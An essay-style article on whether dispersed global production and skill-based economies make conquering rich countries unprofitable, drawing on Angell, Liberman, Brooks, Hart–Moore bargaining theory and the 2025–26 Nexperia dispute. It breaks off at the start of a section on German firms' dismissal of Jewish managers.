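# Globalized production and knowledge economies as deterrents to conquest

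## The claim that modern wealth cannot be captured

Since the early twentieth century, some writers on international relations have argued that conquering a rich industrial country is no longer profitable. They reason that an invader can seize fields, mines and stores of grain and use them much as the previous owner did. But a modern economy depends more on the skills of its people, on suppliers in other countries and on investors who expect their property to be safe, and much of this may be lost after an invasion. If governments know this, rich countries' economies give them some protection from conquest, in addition to their armies and allies.

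Conquest here means taking another state's territory by force and holding it long enough to draw on its economy. Buying up a country's firms does not count, nor does raiding it for valuables and then withdrawing.

The political scientist Stephen Brooks wrote *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest* (1999) in response to Peter Liberman's *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996). Both considered the gain from a territory separately from the cost of the war, and both left out sanctions by outside states, the benefit of neutralizing a hostile neighbour and the military usefulness of the land. They agree that a war of conquest usually loses money once the fighting and the reaction of rival states are counted, but disagree about whether the territory, once held, yields a profit. If it does, only weapons, alliances and the cost of war itself protect a rich country from an ambitious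 neighbour. From here on, "gains from conquest" means what a conqueror can take from a territory each year after paying to hold it, not counting the cost of the war.

### From Angell to Rosecrance

The British writer Norman Angell made the first famous version of the claim in *The Great Illusion* (1910). In the chapter *The Impossibility of Confiscation*, he imagined a German army looting the Bank of England. The Bank held the reserves of the other British banks, so all of them would suspend payment. Bills drawn on London, which foreigners held as if they were gold, would go unpaid, and credit would become scarce and expensive in every other financial centre, including Berlin. The German commander's own bank balance at home would vanish. Angell expected German financiers to force their government to respect private property, and the victors to wonder what they had fought for.

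An accountant Angell knew suggested that an invader could put the British on rations, make them work, and take the rest of what they earned. Angell replied that the profits of railways, mills and music halls depend on people's spending, so the dividends would disappear if the spending stopped. A conqueror could either leave the economy alone, which would make the invasion pointless, or confiscate people's earnings and destroy the source of the profits.

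This second argument has a flaw, which Angell expected economists to point out. A conqueror who takes goods without paying for them does not need customers. Germany later took wealth from France this way. *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II* counts the French occupation payments of 1940 to 1944 among the largest recorded transfers between countries. By its model, paying them meant cutting French consumption by 16 percent for twenty years. J. H. Jones had already offered a more careful version of Angell's case in *The Economics of War and Conquest* (1915). He wrote that conquest can bring some economic gain, but that the expected gain is worth considerably less than the war costs.

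The World Peace Foundation's *The Great Illusion 114 Years On* explains that Angell thought war was irrational, and that statesmen kept choosing it because they held naive beliefs about power and wealth. Many readers misread him as saying that trade had made war impossible, so the First World War seemed to refute him.

Angell based the claim on credit. When it was revived at the end of the Cold War, its defenders based it on skill and information instead. Carl Kaysen's essay *Is War Obsolete?* (1990) was among the first to link falling gains from conquest to the shift from land to human capital, meaning the skills, knowledge and health that let people earn and produce. Stephen Van Evera, in *Primed for Peace* (1990), argued that most of Kaysen's reasons had built up over centuries and so gave little ground for thinking the world safer than in 1914 or 1939. He looked for a cause that had changed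 since 1945.

Van Evera argued that the age of extraction had ended because a high-technology economy needs a free flow of technical and social information, which requires an uncensored press, foreign travel, personal computers and photocopiers. An occupier has reason to forbid these because they also carry subversive ideas. It must either liberalize and lose political control, or keep control and impoverish the territory. He argued that older kinds of factories could stay productive under repression. The Nazis kept production fairly high in France and Czechoslovakia while policing both harshly, and the Soviet government long did the same with its own population, until growth slowed after 1970 and stalled in the 1980s. The Soviet slowdown offers some support for his argument, but Van Evera himself considered the police state only part of its cause, and no occupier had yet tried to hold a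 post-industrial country.

Richard Rosecrance (1996), in *The Rise of the Virtual State*, developed the idea into a theory of where states were heading. A virtual state keeps design, finance and strategy at home, invests in its people, and leaves much of its manufacturing to other countries. He saw Hong Kong as the model for the twenty-first century, as imperial Britain had been for the nineteenth. He argued that a state with lasting access to assets abroad has less need to own them, and so less reason to seize them. His example, which Brooks repeats, was the invasion of Kuwait in August 1990, when Saddam Hussein's forces ransacked the computers in the capital and found that the money in the bank accounts had already been transferred abroad electronically.

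Six years later, Rosecrance (2002) added in *International security and the virtual state* that virtual states can prosper only if great powers act as "shield powers" and hold off predators. This is a large concession, because if Hong Kong or Switzerland needs such protection, its economic form is not what keeps invaders away.

### Liberman's counterclaim and Brooks's reply

Most scholars in the 1990s had a simpler reason for thinking conquest unprofitable. They expected nationalism to make an occupied people strike, sabotage and work slowly, so that the occupier would spend more on suppressing them than it could collect. Liberman called this the quagmire view and looked for evidence in five occupations of industrial societies: Belgium and Luxembourg in the First World War, the Ruhr and Rhineland in 1923–24, the Japanese empire, Nazi-occupied Western Europe, and the Soviet sphere in Eastern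 Europe.

He found that ruthless occupiers can profit from such societies. A harsh enough occupier suppresses resistance and compels collaboration, and a richer country has more to take. He counted two failures, Belgium and the first phase in the Ruhr, and traced both to occupiers who were not ruthless enough. He concluded that a vassal is worth at least half as much to an occupier economically as a committed ally. He also argued that modernization makes conquest easier, partly because the technology that helps dissidents also helps the police who watch them. If he is right, the incentive for aggression among rich countries may be growing.

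Brooks accepted much of this. Liberman had shown that popular resistance has to be investigated in each case and cannot be assumed. Brooks's objections concern how far five cases can support the general thesis.

Brooks argued that Liberman's cases were countries that were easy to occupy. The sample included only countries defeated so completely that the victor could try to extract something from them, and a population unwilling to fight hard against invasion is also likely to give little trouble afterwards. France qualified in 1940, but Britain did not because it held out, and Brooks suspected that a conquered Britain would have resisted far more than France did. This is a sound point about method, but it rests on a conquest that never happened and cannot show how large the bias is.

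The Soviet empire, Liberman's only case from after 1945, fits his thesis badly. Brooks cites an estimate by the RAND research institute that the empire cost as much as 3 percent of Soviet national product in 1980, with 64 percent of that going to Eastern Europe. A 1988 report that put the subsidy to the East European allies at 17 billion dollars a year shocked the Soviet premier, Nikolai Ryzhkov. Liberman had counted the satellite states' military spending as an offset to these subsidies. Brooks doubted that this spending belongs in an economic balance, and that Polish, Czechoslovak or Hungarian troops would have been loyal in a war. Brooks has the stronger argument on the numbers. But the case weakens Liberman's thesis more than it supports Brooks's own theory, because much of the loss went to keeping allies quiet. Brooks also conceded that Eastern Europe lagged too far behind the West to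 be a strong test.

Brooks's own argument does not depend on popular resistance. Even if the occupied population stays calm and keeps working, production may suffer because the territory holds only some of the steps in making each product, the point most important to his account of dispersed manufacturing. Foreign firms may end their alliances with local ones, investors may stay away for fear of confiscation, and close supervision may stifle innovation. Separately, firms that can buy what they want abroad give their governments less reason to invade. Brooks considered none of these effects decisive alone, but thought that together they make the gains from conquest much lower than in earlier eras, though not zero, and only in the most advanced countries. His 2005 book, *Producing Security*, covers the security effects of multinational production at greater length.

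### Four premises

Angell, Van Evera, Rosecrance and Brooks emphasise different things, but a claim strong enough to count as a restraint on war needs all of the following:

1. Output in the conquered territory falls steeply when its people, its suppliers and its investors stop cooperating.
2. The conqueror can neither compel that cooperation nor replace it.
3. The conqueror also loses access to production, finance and technology outside the territory.
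4. Leaders know all this before they attack, and give it weight against their other reasons for attacking.

The fall in output matters little unless the conqueror cannot reverse it. If engineers work well enough under threat, or if the conqueror's own engineers can take over their jobs, the loss is temporary. Liberman mainly attacks the claim that the conqueror cannot reverse the fall. He rejected Van Evera's earlier argument that the measures used to compel workers themselves destroy output, and Brooks replied that an obedient workforce is not enough.

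Losing access to the outside world further reduces output in the conquered territory, since a factory without imported parts stands idle. It also damages the conqueror's own industry at home, and that loss would arise even if the territory were profitable. Angell's bank run is an example of the loss at home.

The last premise is about what leaders believe, and deterrence depends on it. It can fail because leaders misjudge the economics. Angell was confident that conquest did not pay but complained that governments thought it did, which is the illusion his title refers to. Leaders may also understand the economics and invade anyway, for security, for territory they regard as historically theirs, or to protect their own position at home. Kaysen, commenting on Randall Forsberg's arms-control proposals, agreed with her about the balance of risk and reward in major war, but thought the step from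 the end of major war to the end of all war was too large.

### A simple account of the gain

A small piece of arithmetic makes it easier to see what the premises have to establish. The numbers below are invented for illustration and estimate nothing. Let Y be the territory's yearly output before the war, d the share of that output lost through conquest, t the share of the remainder that the conqueror takes, and a the yearly cost of holding the territory. Then

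Annual gain = t(1 − d)Y − a

Suppose the conqueror takes 30 percent of output (t = 0.3) and spends 5 a year on garrisons and administration (a = 5), measured in the same unit as output.

| Territory | Y | d | Output left | Conqueror's take | Annual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming economy | 100 | 0.1 | 90 | 27 | 22 |
| Knowledge economy of equal size | 100 | 0.6 | 40 | 12 | 7 |
| Knowledge economy five times richer | 500 | 0.6 | 200 | 60 | 55 |

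The claim holds between two economies of equal size, where the one that depends on skill yields less than a third as much. But knowledge economies are usually much richer than farming ones. In the last row, the conqueror destroys 60 percent of a far larger output and still collects two and a half times what the farmland gives. The rich economy would have to lose 82 percent of its output to yield as little as the farming economy, and about 97 percent for the conqueror to gain nothing. As Liberman argues, richer countries offer more to plunder, so evidence that conquest damages an economy does not show that conquest is unprofitable unless the damage is compared with the size of what remains.

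The account is generous to the conqueror. It gives the rich country the same holding cost as the poor one, although skilled work is harder to supervise. If a were 25, the rich economy's yield would drop from 55 to 35, which is still more than 22. Brooks expected the damage to accumulate as investment dried up and innovation slowed, and if d rose from 0.6 to 0.9, the yield would shrink from 55 to 10. A conqueror also cannot choose t freely, because taking more may drive people to work less or to leave, which raises d. Liberman in effect held that ruthlessness raises t without raising d very much, and Van Evera held the opposite for modern economies. They disagree about how t and d move together, which arithmetic cannot settle.

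The formula also omits damage to the conqueror's own economy. If the conqueror's home output were 2,000 and broken trade cut it by 3 percent, the conqueror would lose 60 a year, more than the 55 gained from the richest territory in the table. So the claim can hold even when the occupation itself is profitable, provided the loss at home is large enough and lasts.

### Denial and punishment

Strategists distinguish between two ways of discouraging an attack. Deterrence by punishment threatens the attacker with harm afterwards, as when a nuclear power promises to retaliate against cities. Deterrence by denial persuades the attacker that it will not get what it wants, usually because the defence is strong enough to hold the ground. The argument about modern wealth is also about denial, but in this case the attacker may well take the ground and still not get the prize, which is small or out of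 reach by the time the attacker arrives.

Denial of this kind is more credible than a threat to punish, which depends on somebody's willingness to carry it out after the conquest, when doing so may hurt their own side. The conquered economy loses value without any such decision by a government. An engineer takes a job abroad, a supplier stops shipping to a war zone, or a bank declines to renew a loan, each for private reasons that an aggressor cannot bargain away in one negotiation.

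The third premise involves both denial and punishment. If parts stop arriving at a captured factory, the factory is worth less to the conqueror, which is denial. If other states ban exports to the conqueror's own factories, that is punishment, and the strength of the threat depends on their resolve. Rosecrance described the withdrawal of capital, markets and technology as punishment. He gave the example of China, whose growth depended on exports that in turn depended on foreign direct investment (businesses that foreigners build or buy in a country in order to control them). Losing that investment would hurt China whatever territory its army held.

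Denial, unlike punishment, can impose only a limited loss on an attacker. In the worked example, if conquest stopped output completely, the conqueror would lose the 5 a year it spent on the garrison, and it could end that loss by leaving. This would deter an attacker who wants money, but one who wants the land for its position, or to keep it from a rival, would face a small cost.

Van Evera noted that if industrial regions add little to the power of whoever holds them, other states have less reason to fight when an aggressor takes one, so the aggressor may expect weaker opposition. He thought this would do net harm only if the new economics weakened defenders' will without changing aggressors' motives, and he saw no clear reason to expect that. An aggressor who never wanted the income would be an exception, because its motives would not change.

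## Production spread across many countries

The output lost in a conquest depends partly on how much of each product the territory makes itself. A country that makes whole cars can go on making them after an invasion as long as its workers keep working, but one that makes only gearboxes also needs carmakers abroad to keep buying them.

For most of the industrial age, manufacturers kept the steps in making a complicated product close together. The economist Richard Baldwin, in Chicago Booth's *Globalization Is Close to Its 'Holy Cow' Moment*, recalls visiting Toyota's plant in Nagoya, Japan, in 1987. Nearly all the suppliers of the car's components were within walking distance, because it was hard to coordinate such work from far away. Cheaper computing and telecommunications then removed this constraint, and firms moved single stages of production to countries with lower wages, sending their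 technology along with the jobs. Economists call a sequence of production steps spread across countries a global value chain.

### One link of a chain

An army that captured Nagoya in 1987 would have held most of what it needed to build cars, but Brooks argued that such concentrated production had become unusual. One country may now make a car's engine, a second the body panels, a third the suspension and a fourth the transmission, so an invader who wants the whole car has to conquer all four or get the missing parts some other way. He thought production had dispersed most in industries with heavy research spending and large economies of scale, such as machinery, computers, electronic components and transport equipment. A conqueror would most want these same industries because they add to its military power.

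One of three objections Brooks considered is that a captured transmission factory is still valuable. He agreed, but thought it worth proportionately less than it would be as part of a complete industry, because the conqueror must pay to build plants for the other parts, convert existing ones, or buy the parts on the open market. However, the factory's previous owners also relied on parts from abroad, so the conqueror is worse off than they were only if foreign firms refuse to deal with it or charge it more.

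Critics might also say that the conqueror could sell the transmissions on the world market, and Brooks conceded that this could be profitable. If the part is important and few others make it, the conqueror may have significant influence over its price. How long that influence lasts depends on how quickly buyers can find another supplier, and many multinational firms deliberately keep several.

He expected buyers to leave even if the conqueror charged a normal price, because a counterattack might destroy the factory or the conqueror might confiscate property. Fighting also disrupts transport, and sanctions have followed most conquests since 1950. A foreign firm that owns the factory is also unlikely to pay for new technology there, so the factory soon becomes outdated.

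The price a factory can charge depends on its buyers' alternatives. Suppose a carmaker sells a car for 20,000. It spends 2,000 on the transmission, 12,000 on other parts and materials, and 6,000 on buildings and staff that it must pay for even if it makes no car. Each transmission costs the factory 800 to make. If the carmaker cannot get a transmission anywhere else, it loses 6,000 by making no car, so it would rather pay any price below 8,000 than make none.

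| Situation after the conquest | Price of a transmission | Left for the conqueror |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers carry on as before | 2,000 | 1,200 |
| Buyers have other suppliers and demand a discount for the risk | 1,500 | 700 |
| Buyers have no other supplier for the time being | up to 8,000 | up to 7,200 |
| The factory cannot get a part it needs from abroad | no sales | 0 |

The same factory can be worth nothing or six times its normal profit. Brooks's argument holds only if the second or fourth row is the usual case, at least after the first few months.

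The remaining objection is that most multinational firms have their head offices in rich countries, so a conqueror of such a country might collect profits from factories all over the world. Brooks replied that those profits depend on finished products, which become harder to make when the conquest has disrupted part of the production chain. Firms could also redirect the money to their regional headquarters abroad. Even if the profits did arrive, he thought they would be much less useful than factories that could quickly add to the conqueror's military strength.

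### Alliances between firms

Technology development has also spread across countries, through agreements between firms to work together. As research became more expensive and risky, companies that had guarded their technology began to share it, often with competitors. In 1992 IBM of the United States, Siemens of Germany and Toshiba of Japan agreed to share the cost of developing a new semiconductor chip. Brooks cites a count of such agreements in information technology and biotechnology that rose from an average of 6.5 a year in 1970–75 to 271.3 a year in 1984–87. By many estimates, more than 90 percent of alliances linked firms in Western Europe, the United States and Japan. These figures are decades old, so they are evidence only for the period when Brooks was writing.

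An invader who captures one partner may get only part of a technology, and the foreign partners may then end the alliance for the same reasons that buyers leave a captured factory. Brooks added that the invader may also harm its own companies if they rely on research partners in the country it attacks, because the fighting may destroy laboratories they need. This argument assumes that firms still belong to particular countries. Brooks cited studies which found that a firm's national origin still mattered a great deal, although some writers in the 1990s thought that firms no longer had a nationality.

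A foreign factory or an alliance between firms can also reduce the economic damage that an invasion does to the invader, a possibility that Brooks did not develop. Baldwin points out that know-how can be used in two places at once. A country that has spent years making parts for foreign firms may have learned enough to replace some of the supply links that its invasion breaks.

### Has production become less dispersed?

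Brooks relied on figures from 1985 to 1995. The newest data come from several organisations that do not measure quite the same things.

Ordinary trade statistics count the full price of a good whenever it crosses a border. If a country imports parts for $7,000 and uses them in a car that it exports for $20,000, the statistics record $20,000 of exports, although the country added only $13,000. Statistics on trade in value added count that $13,000 separately from the imported parts, so they are a better guide to how much of a product an invader would find in one place. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, compiles the main set.

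The OECD's *Global value chains remain at record highs in 2024 despite global shocks* (2026) puts trade linked to value chains at about 17 percent of world output in 2024. As a share of trade, it is 46.3 percent, slightly below its 2022 peak of 48 percent, according to Stolzenburg's World Trade Organization post *Rewiring global value chains in a changing global environment* (2026).

Brooks used American data on trade inside firms. The closest recent equivalent is the data on trade between related companies in the U.S. Census Bureau's *U.S. Goods Trade*. The latest source on foreign direct investment (FDI) is the *World Investment Report 2026* from UNCTAD, the United Nations body for trade and development. Global Issues' *Global Value Chain Trade Reaches Historic Highs, Despite Push for Reshoring* (2026) reports OECD figures on the output of multinationals' foreign businesses.

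| Measure | Brooks's figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Multinationals' foreign production, compared with trade | $7 trillion in sales, against $3 trillion of trade between unrelated firms (1992) | $25.6 trillion in output, against $26.6 trillion of all trade (2023) |
| US exports that go to related firms | one third (1989) | 33 percent (2025) |
| US imports that come from related firms | over 40 percent (1989) | 49 percent (2025) |
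| FDI worldwide, per year | $315 billion (1995) | $1.6 trillion (2025) |

In the top row, the later figure includes trade within firms and the earlier one does not, so the row is not evidence that foreign production has lost ground to trade. In the American data, trade within firms has kept its share of exports and increased its share of imports since 1989, though in 2025 it grew more slowly than total trade (2.1 percent versus 4.8 percent).

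The figures overstate the increase in FDI because they are not adjusted for inflation and include some money that only passes through financial centres on its way elsewhere. UNCTAD notes that FDI has been weak since 2010, while trade and world output have grown steadily. The surge Brooks described has ended, but the businesses it created still exist.

Many governments have since urged firms to bring production home, which economists call reshoring. The OECD finds little evidence that reshoring was widespread in 2023–24, although it calls its estimates experimental. Most of the economies it covers relied more on foreign inputs in 2024 than in 2011, by its measure. BOFIT's *Weekly Review 40/2025* (2025), from a research institute at the Bank of Finland, found no significant decoupling between the United States and China in the OECD's data, though the shares it quotes end in 2022.

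UNCTAD found that the value of new foreign factories announced by companies, excluding strategic industries such as semiconductors, was 17 percent lower in 2021–25 than in 2015–19. It interprets this as weaker growth in international production networks. However, firms have not generally moved production closer to home. Stolzenburg describes value chains as becoming more regional, while UNCTAD sees no broad move to regional investment. Both may be right, since existing trade and new factories can follow different patterns. Reshoring had not reduced the dispersion of production by 2024, but the available value-added data predate the trade disputes of 2025 and 2026.

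The same statistics show a limit to Brooks's suggestion that an invader might get only a very small part of the chain. In manufacturing, the OECD puts the domestic share of value added at 62 to 65 percent on average in its member countries, and at 75 to 77 percent in large emerging economies. An invader would therefore usually find most of the value in the conquered country, even if it found only a small part of some products. Losing foreign inputs can still reduce the value of output by more than the inputs are worth, because a car without a transmission is worth less than 90 percent of a complete car. Value-added statistics cannot show how much output would fall, because that depends on which parts are missing and how soon the conqueror can replace them.

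### Buying instead of conquering

Like Rosecrance, Brooks also thought that states have less reason to invade when their firms can buy what they want abroad. Buying spares them the fighting, the cost of governing and the diplomatic isolation of conquest. This option was much less important among rich countries in Angell's day. In 1914, 76 percent of the world's foreign direct investment was outside North America and Europe. By 1993, Western Europe had 43 percent of it and North America 27 percent.

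His example was Canada. The United States could conquer it easily, he wrote, but had no reason to, because American companies already controlled much of its economy. By 1989 a quarter of Canada's 500 largest corporations were subsidiaries of American ones. The example fits his argument but does not prove it, because the two countries are also allies, democracies and long at peace, any of which could explain why there was no invasion.

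Foreign investments have often given states a reason to invade, to protect those investments from unrest or a rival. Brooks thought that spreading production across many countries had weakened this motive. If supply from one country stops, a firm that depends on that country's mines might ask its government to send troops, but a firm with suppliers in ten countries can buy more from the other nine.

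Brooks also noted that the four countries most capable of conquering an advanced economy (the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and France) were among the five largest sources of FDI. UNCTAD's ranking by the amount invested in 2025 puts the United States first, Japan second and China third, with Germany, the United Kingdom and France further down. Annual figures fluctuate, but China's position matters because his argument implies that a state with so much investment abroad should have less interest in conquest.

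A state can buy foreign assets instead of conquering territory only while other countries let its firms invest. According to UNCTAD, 52 economies now screen foreign investments for risks to national security, up from 21 a decade ago. They reject fewer than 1 percent of the investments they review, so most purchases can still go ahead. But the reviews concentrate on critical technologies, data infrastructure and other sensitive assets, which a state seeking power would most want to own. Some firms may also not apply because they expect a refusal, and the rejection rate doesn't count them.

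Ownership can also be less secure than it seems. A government may allow a purchase and take control away years later, as the Dutch government did with a Chinese-owned chip company.

### The Nexperia dispute

Nexperia is based in Nijmegen, in the Netherlands, and began as part of the electronics company Philips. It makes simple, cheap chips that carmakers and other manufacturers use in large numbers. The Chinese company Wingtech bought it between 2018 and 2020 for more than 30 billion yuan, about $4.5 billion.

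Nexperia made wafers, the silicon discs that hold the chips, in Europe and shipped them to China, where workers cut them up, packaged the chips and tested them (Evertiq, *Nexperia dispute deepens as China unit launches independent chip production*, 2026). The head of its Chinese business, one of the parties to the control dispute, said that before the dispute about 70 percent of the company's shipments came from one plant in Dongguan, in southern China (Yicai Global, *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*, 2026).

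In September 2025 the Dutch government used the Goods Availability Act to intervene in Nexperia, citing concerns about its management and Europe's chip supply. The next month an Amsterdam court suspended Wingtech's founder, Zhang Xuezheng, as a director of Nexperia and placed nearly all of Wingtech's votes under an independent administrator. Yicai Global reported these events in *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026).

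China stopped exports of Nexperia's finished chips on 4 October. Carmakers soon faced shortages and delays, according to Jacobs in *Nexperia and Wingtech feud escalates, raising new fears of global chip disruptions*. The Chinese business declared itself independent of the Dutch management, and the European headquarters stopped sending it wafers, saying the business had not paid for them. China eased the export ban in early November. Avcioglu (2026) explains in *Chinese chip firm Wingtech files lawsuit against Nexperia Netherlands over control dispute* that the Dutch government suspended its order the same month after talks with China, but the court's measures stayed in force.

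Each side then worked to replace the half it had lost. In March 2026 the Chinese business announced that it was making its own chips from larger wafers than Nexperia used in Europe. It did not name its supplier, though Zhang controls a factory in Shanghai that makes wafers of that size. By September, according to Yicai Global, the business had rebuilt a supply chain in China and resumed work at the Dongguan plant. The Dutch side increased production outside China and said in May that it expected deliveries to return gradually to normal during 2026. Its plans included a $300 million expansion in Malaysia.

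Wingtech and Nexperia are still in court. Wingtech sued in China in May for 8 billion yuan and to regain control of Nexperia. Nexperia replied by publishing a list of complaints, including refused wafer deliveries, withheld payments, misused company seals and unauthorised bank accounts, according to Evertiq's *Wingtech sues Nexperia leadership* (2026). Li's *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (2026) reports that in early November Nexperia sought $2 billion in damages from Wingtech and three other defendants for setting up a rival supply chain.

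Later that month the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to stop obstructing Nexperia and to withdraw its claims in China, with penalties of up to 300 million euros. Wingtech said it would appeal and that the ruling had no effect in China, according to *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Court-appointed officials are now asking investors whether they would buy a stake in Nexperia. The officials deny planning to split the company, but Wingtech says they proposed separating the Chinese operations, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026).

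This case tests Brooks's answer about headquarters unusually well, although it was not a conquest and the Netherlands was not trying to take an income from the company. The Dutch authorities had legal control of the head office, but not of the plant that finished most of the chips. Managers in Dongguan stopped following instructions, and the Chinese government supported them. An invader who captured a multinational's head office could expect similar trouble from its foreign subsidiaries, probably worse.

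The effect on output did not last as long as the argument requires. Within about a year, both halves had replaced much of what they had lost, with help from governments and owners willing to pay for it. The chips were simple, so recovery may take longer for more complex products. Carmakers, meanwhile, could not switch suppliers quickly enough to avoid shortages, even of cheap parts. In October 2025, fewer buyers than Brooks expected kept several suppliers and moved away from trouble.

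### Chokepoints

The shortages suggest that dispersed production can leave power concentrated. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argued in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) that economic networks spread power unevenly because they tend to form hubs that most of the traffic passes through. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what others do or cut them off. Their main cases were the internet and SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments. They were writing about pressure between states in peacetime, but an invader might also take a hub to use it in this way.

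A product can cross many borders even though only one or two countries can carry out a particular step. Measures of value chains count the border crossings, not the alternative suppliers for each step. Investment in strategic industries is unusually concentrated. UNCTAD calculates that the top three investing economies accounted on average for 69 percent of the value of new projects in these industries in 2020–25, compared with 32 percent in others. For the top three recipients, the shares were 50 and 26 percent. UNCTAD also describes semiconductor production as concentrated in a few leading firms and manufacturing centres, of which Taiwan's chip plants are the best-known example.

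Brooks's concession about prices allows for some of this. If a captured link in a production chain is hard to replace, its holder can raise the price or demand political favours, and a calculation of the territory's income does not include that gain. The problem is larger by Brooks's own standard, since he said he was interested in whether conquest increases the conqueror's power relative to other states. By that standard, an invader could gain from a factory that produced nothing, if its rivals needed the factory more than it did. Preventing the invader from using the factory would then not be enough to deter it.

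Capturing chokepoints may still not be worth a war. In the Nexperia dispute, China put pressure on the Netherlands without invading anyone, by using a plant already on Chinese territory. Conquest would add only the chokepoints that a state could not build or buy. China's leverage was also short-lived, because Nexperia and its customers started looking for other sources as soon as China used it. Other states can also use their own chokepoints against an invader.

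A chokepoint gives a conqueror lasting power only if others cannot rebuild it quickly and the conqueror can keep it running. These conditions conflict because the production steps that are hardest to copy usually depend on specialised machines from abroad and people with years of experience, and the conqueror may lose both.

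## Skills that stay with the person, and what happens when a firm is seized

To run a captured factory, a conqueror needs its staff as well as its suppliers and buyers. Soldiers cannot take an engineer's skill and give it to someone else, as they can with a machine. Economists call such a skill inalienable, meaning that nobody can separate it from its holder and own it. They worked out the consequences by studying ordinary companies, mostly to explain why firms buy one another.

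### What an owner controls

In 1986 the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart asked why a company would buy its supplier when it could sign a contract with it. They argued that no contract covers everything that may happen, and that the owner of an asset decides how to use it in the cases the contract leaves out. *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) narrowed ownership to the right to keep other people away from the asset. The owner of a machine decides who may work on it, and the owner of an insurance company's client list decides who may see it.

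This right gives the owner some influence over people, because workers who need the machine to be productive have a reason to please whoever can lock them out. But they can also leave and take their skills with them. Hart and Moore wrote that buying a firm gives a boss no direct control over the workers' human capital, "in the absence of slavery". Moore (1991) likewise wrote in *The Firm as a Collection of Assets* that nobody can buy or sell human capital, so people influence one another by controlling physical capital.

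### Dividing the output

Suppose a factory produces 30 a year without its engineers and 100 with them. Brooks expected a gap of this kind in advanced manufacturing, where he thought many machines would be much less useful without the workers trained to run and service them. The owner and the engineers have to agree on how to divide the 100.

Moore, in *Introductory Remarks on Grossman and Hart, JPE, 1986*, explains the theory with a simple rule in which each side gets what it would have had without a deal, plus half of the extra value the deal creates. If the engineers have no other work, the deal creates 100 − 30 = 70. The owner gets 30 + 35 = 65, and the engineers get 35. If they could earn 20 elsewhere, the deal creates only 50, so the owner gets 30 + 25 = 55 and the engineers get 45.

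A conqueror who seizes the machines takes the owner's place in this bargain. The conqueror gets 30 of the 100 from the machines alone and another 25 or 35 if the engineers cooperate, just as the previous owner did. The inalienability of skills lowers the gains from conquest only if the engineers treat the new owner differently, by leaving, refusing to work, or working badly.

The numbers also depend on the bargaining rule. Moore notes that the economists David de Meza and Ben Lockwood showed in 1998 that a different rule can radically change the theory's predictions. Under their rule, a job offer matters only if it beats what the engineers would get by staying. Suppose that while the two sides argue, the owner can run the machines alone and the engineers earn nothing. They would settle on 65 for the owner and 35 for the engineers. An outside offer of 20 would change nothing because it is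 less than 35, so the owner would keep 65 in both cases.

### Learning new skills

Hart and Moore were mainly interested in how ownership affects people's willingness to acquire skills. In one example, a chef on a yacht can spend 100 learning a cuisine that a tycoon values at 240. Nobody else would pay for it, and the parties cannot write a binding contract in advance. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef will later need both the skipper and the tycoon to agree. An equal three-way split gives him 80, less than he spent, so he does not learn the cuisine. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the chef needs only the tycoon's agreement and gets 120, so he learns it. The skipper is easy to replace, and making him the owner only adds another person who takes a share.

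A conqueror who took the yacht from the tycoon would be in much the same position as the skipper. The chef might go on cooking the dishes he already knows, but he would have little reason to learn new ones. If this is a fair picture of an occupied economy, some of the loss comes slowly, as skills go out of date and nobody renews them. But this loss occurs only if the conqueror adds another claim on the output, because a conqueror who replaced the tycoon as both owner and customer would leave the chef's incentives unchanged.

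### Borrowing against one's own skill

Hart and Moore's *A Theory of Debt Based on the Inalienability of Human Capital* (circulated in 1991, published in 1994) uses the same idea to explain lending. In their model, an entrepreneur borrows money for a project that needs his skill. He can promise to repay, but he cannot bind himself to keep working. If he walks away, the lender gets the equipment but not his skill.

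In their numerical example, the project earns 10 a year and the equipment is worth nothing to anyone else. The lender can make the borrower pay 8 at the end of the first year, leaving him only 2, because if he refuses, the lender can seize the whole 10 he has just earned. The lender cannot hold him to the same terms for a second year, because before that year's work begins he can threaten to quit and bargain his share up to 5. Because lenders know this, they refuse to finance some projects that would have made a profit.

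A conqueror that demands tribute from skilled people has a similar problem. It can take most of what they have already produced, but a smaller share of what they produce later. This difference matters more in an economy that depends on future work than in one with large stores of goods such as grain.

All of this assumes that an entrepreneur who quits can lose nothing worse than the equipment. Hart and Moore explicitly leave out jail and physical punishment. Moore similarly calls the 1986 work a model of power in a society with a legal structure, but an occupying army can ignore the law.

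### What force changes

Suppose the conqueror threatens to imprison any engineers who refuse to work, and the engineers consider prison as bad as losing 40. Their alternative to a deal is now worth −40, so the deal creates 100 − 30 + 40 = 110, and the conqueror gets 30 + 55 = 85. The same rule gives the following results for other alternatives.

| What the engineers have if they refuse | Conqueror's share | Engineers' share |
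|---|---|---|
| A good job abroad, worth 60 | 35 | 65 |
| A modest job elsewhere, worth 20 | 55 | 45 |
| Nothing | 65 | 35 |
| Prison, as bad as losing 40 | 85 | 15 |
| A punishment as bad as losing 70 | 100 | 0 |

The conqueror can raise its share from 35 to 65 just by closing the border. If it also threatens people with prison, it can get more than a lawful owner could. The engineers still have their skills but can no longer use them to bargain.

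The table assumes that frightened engineers work as well as free ones. If the threat of prison cut output from 100 to 70, the conqueror would still get 70, more than the 65 it gets from free engineers with no other job. Output would have to fall below 60 before the threat lost the conqueror more than it gained, leaving aside the wages of guards and inspectors. So inalienability alone does not prove that a conqueror gains little. The gain depends on how badly people work under threat and how much it costs to watch them, and the theory of the firm is not meant to measure either.

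### German firms that dismissed their Jewish managers

In the bargaining example, the engineers are irreplaceable, but a real company may find new ones. Huber, Lindenthal and Waldinger (2021), in *Discrimination, Managers, and Firm Performance*, measured how much it hurt large German companies to lose some of their senior managers after the Nazis took power in January 1933.

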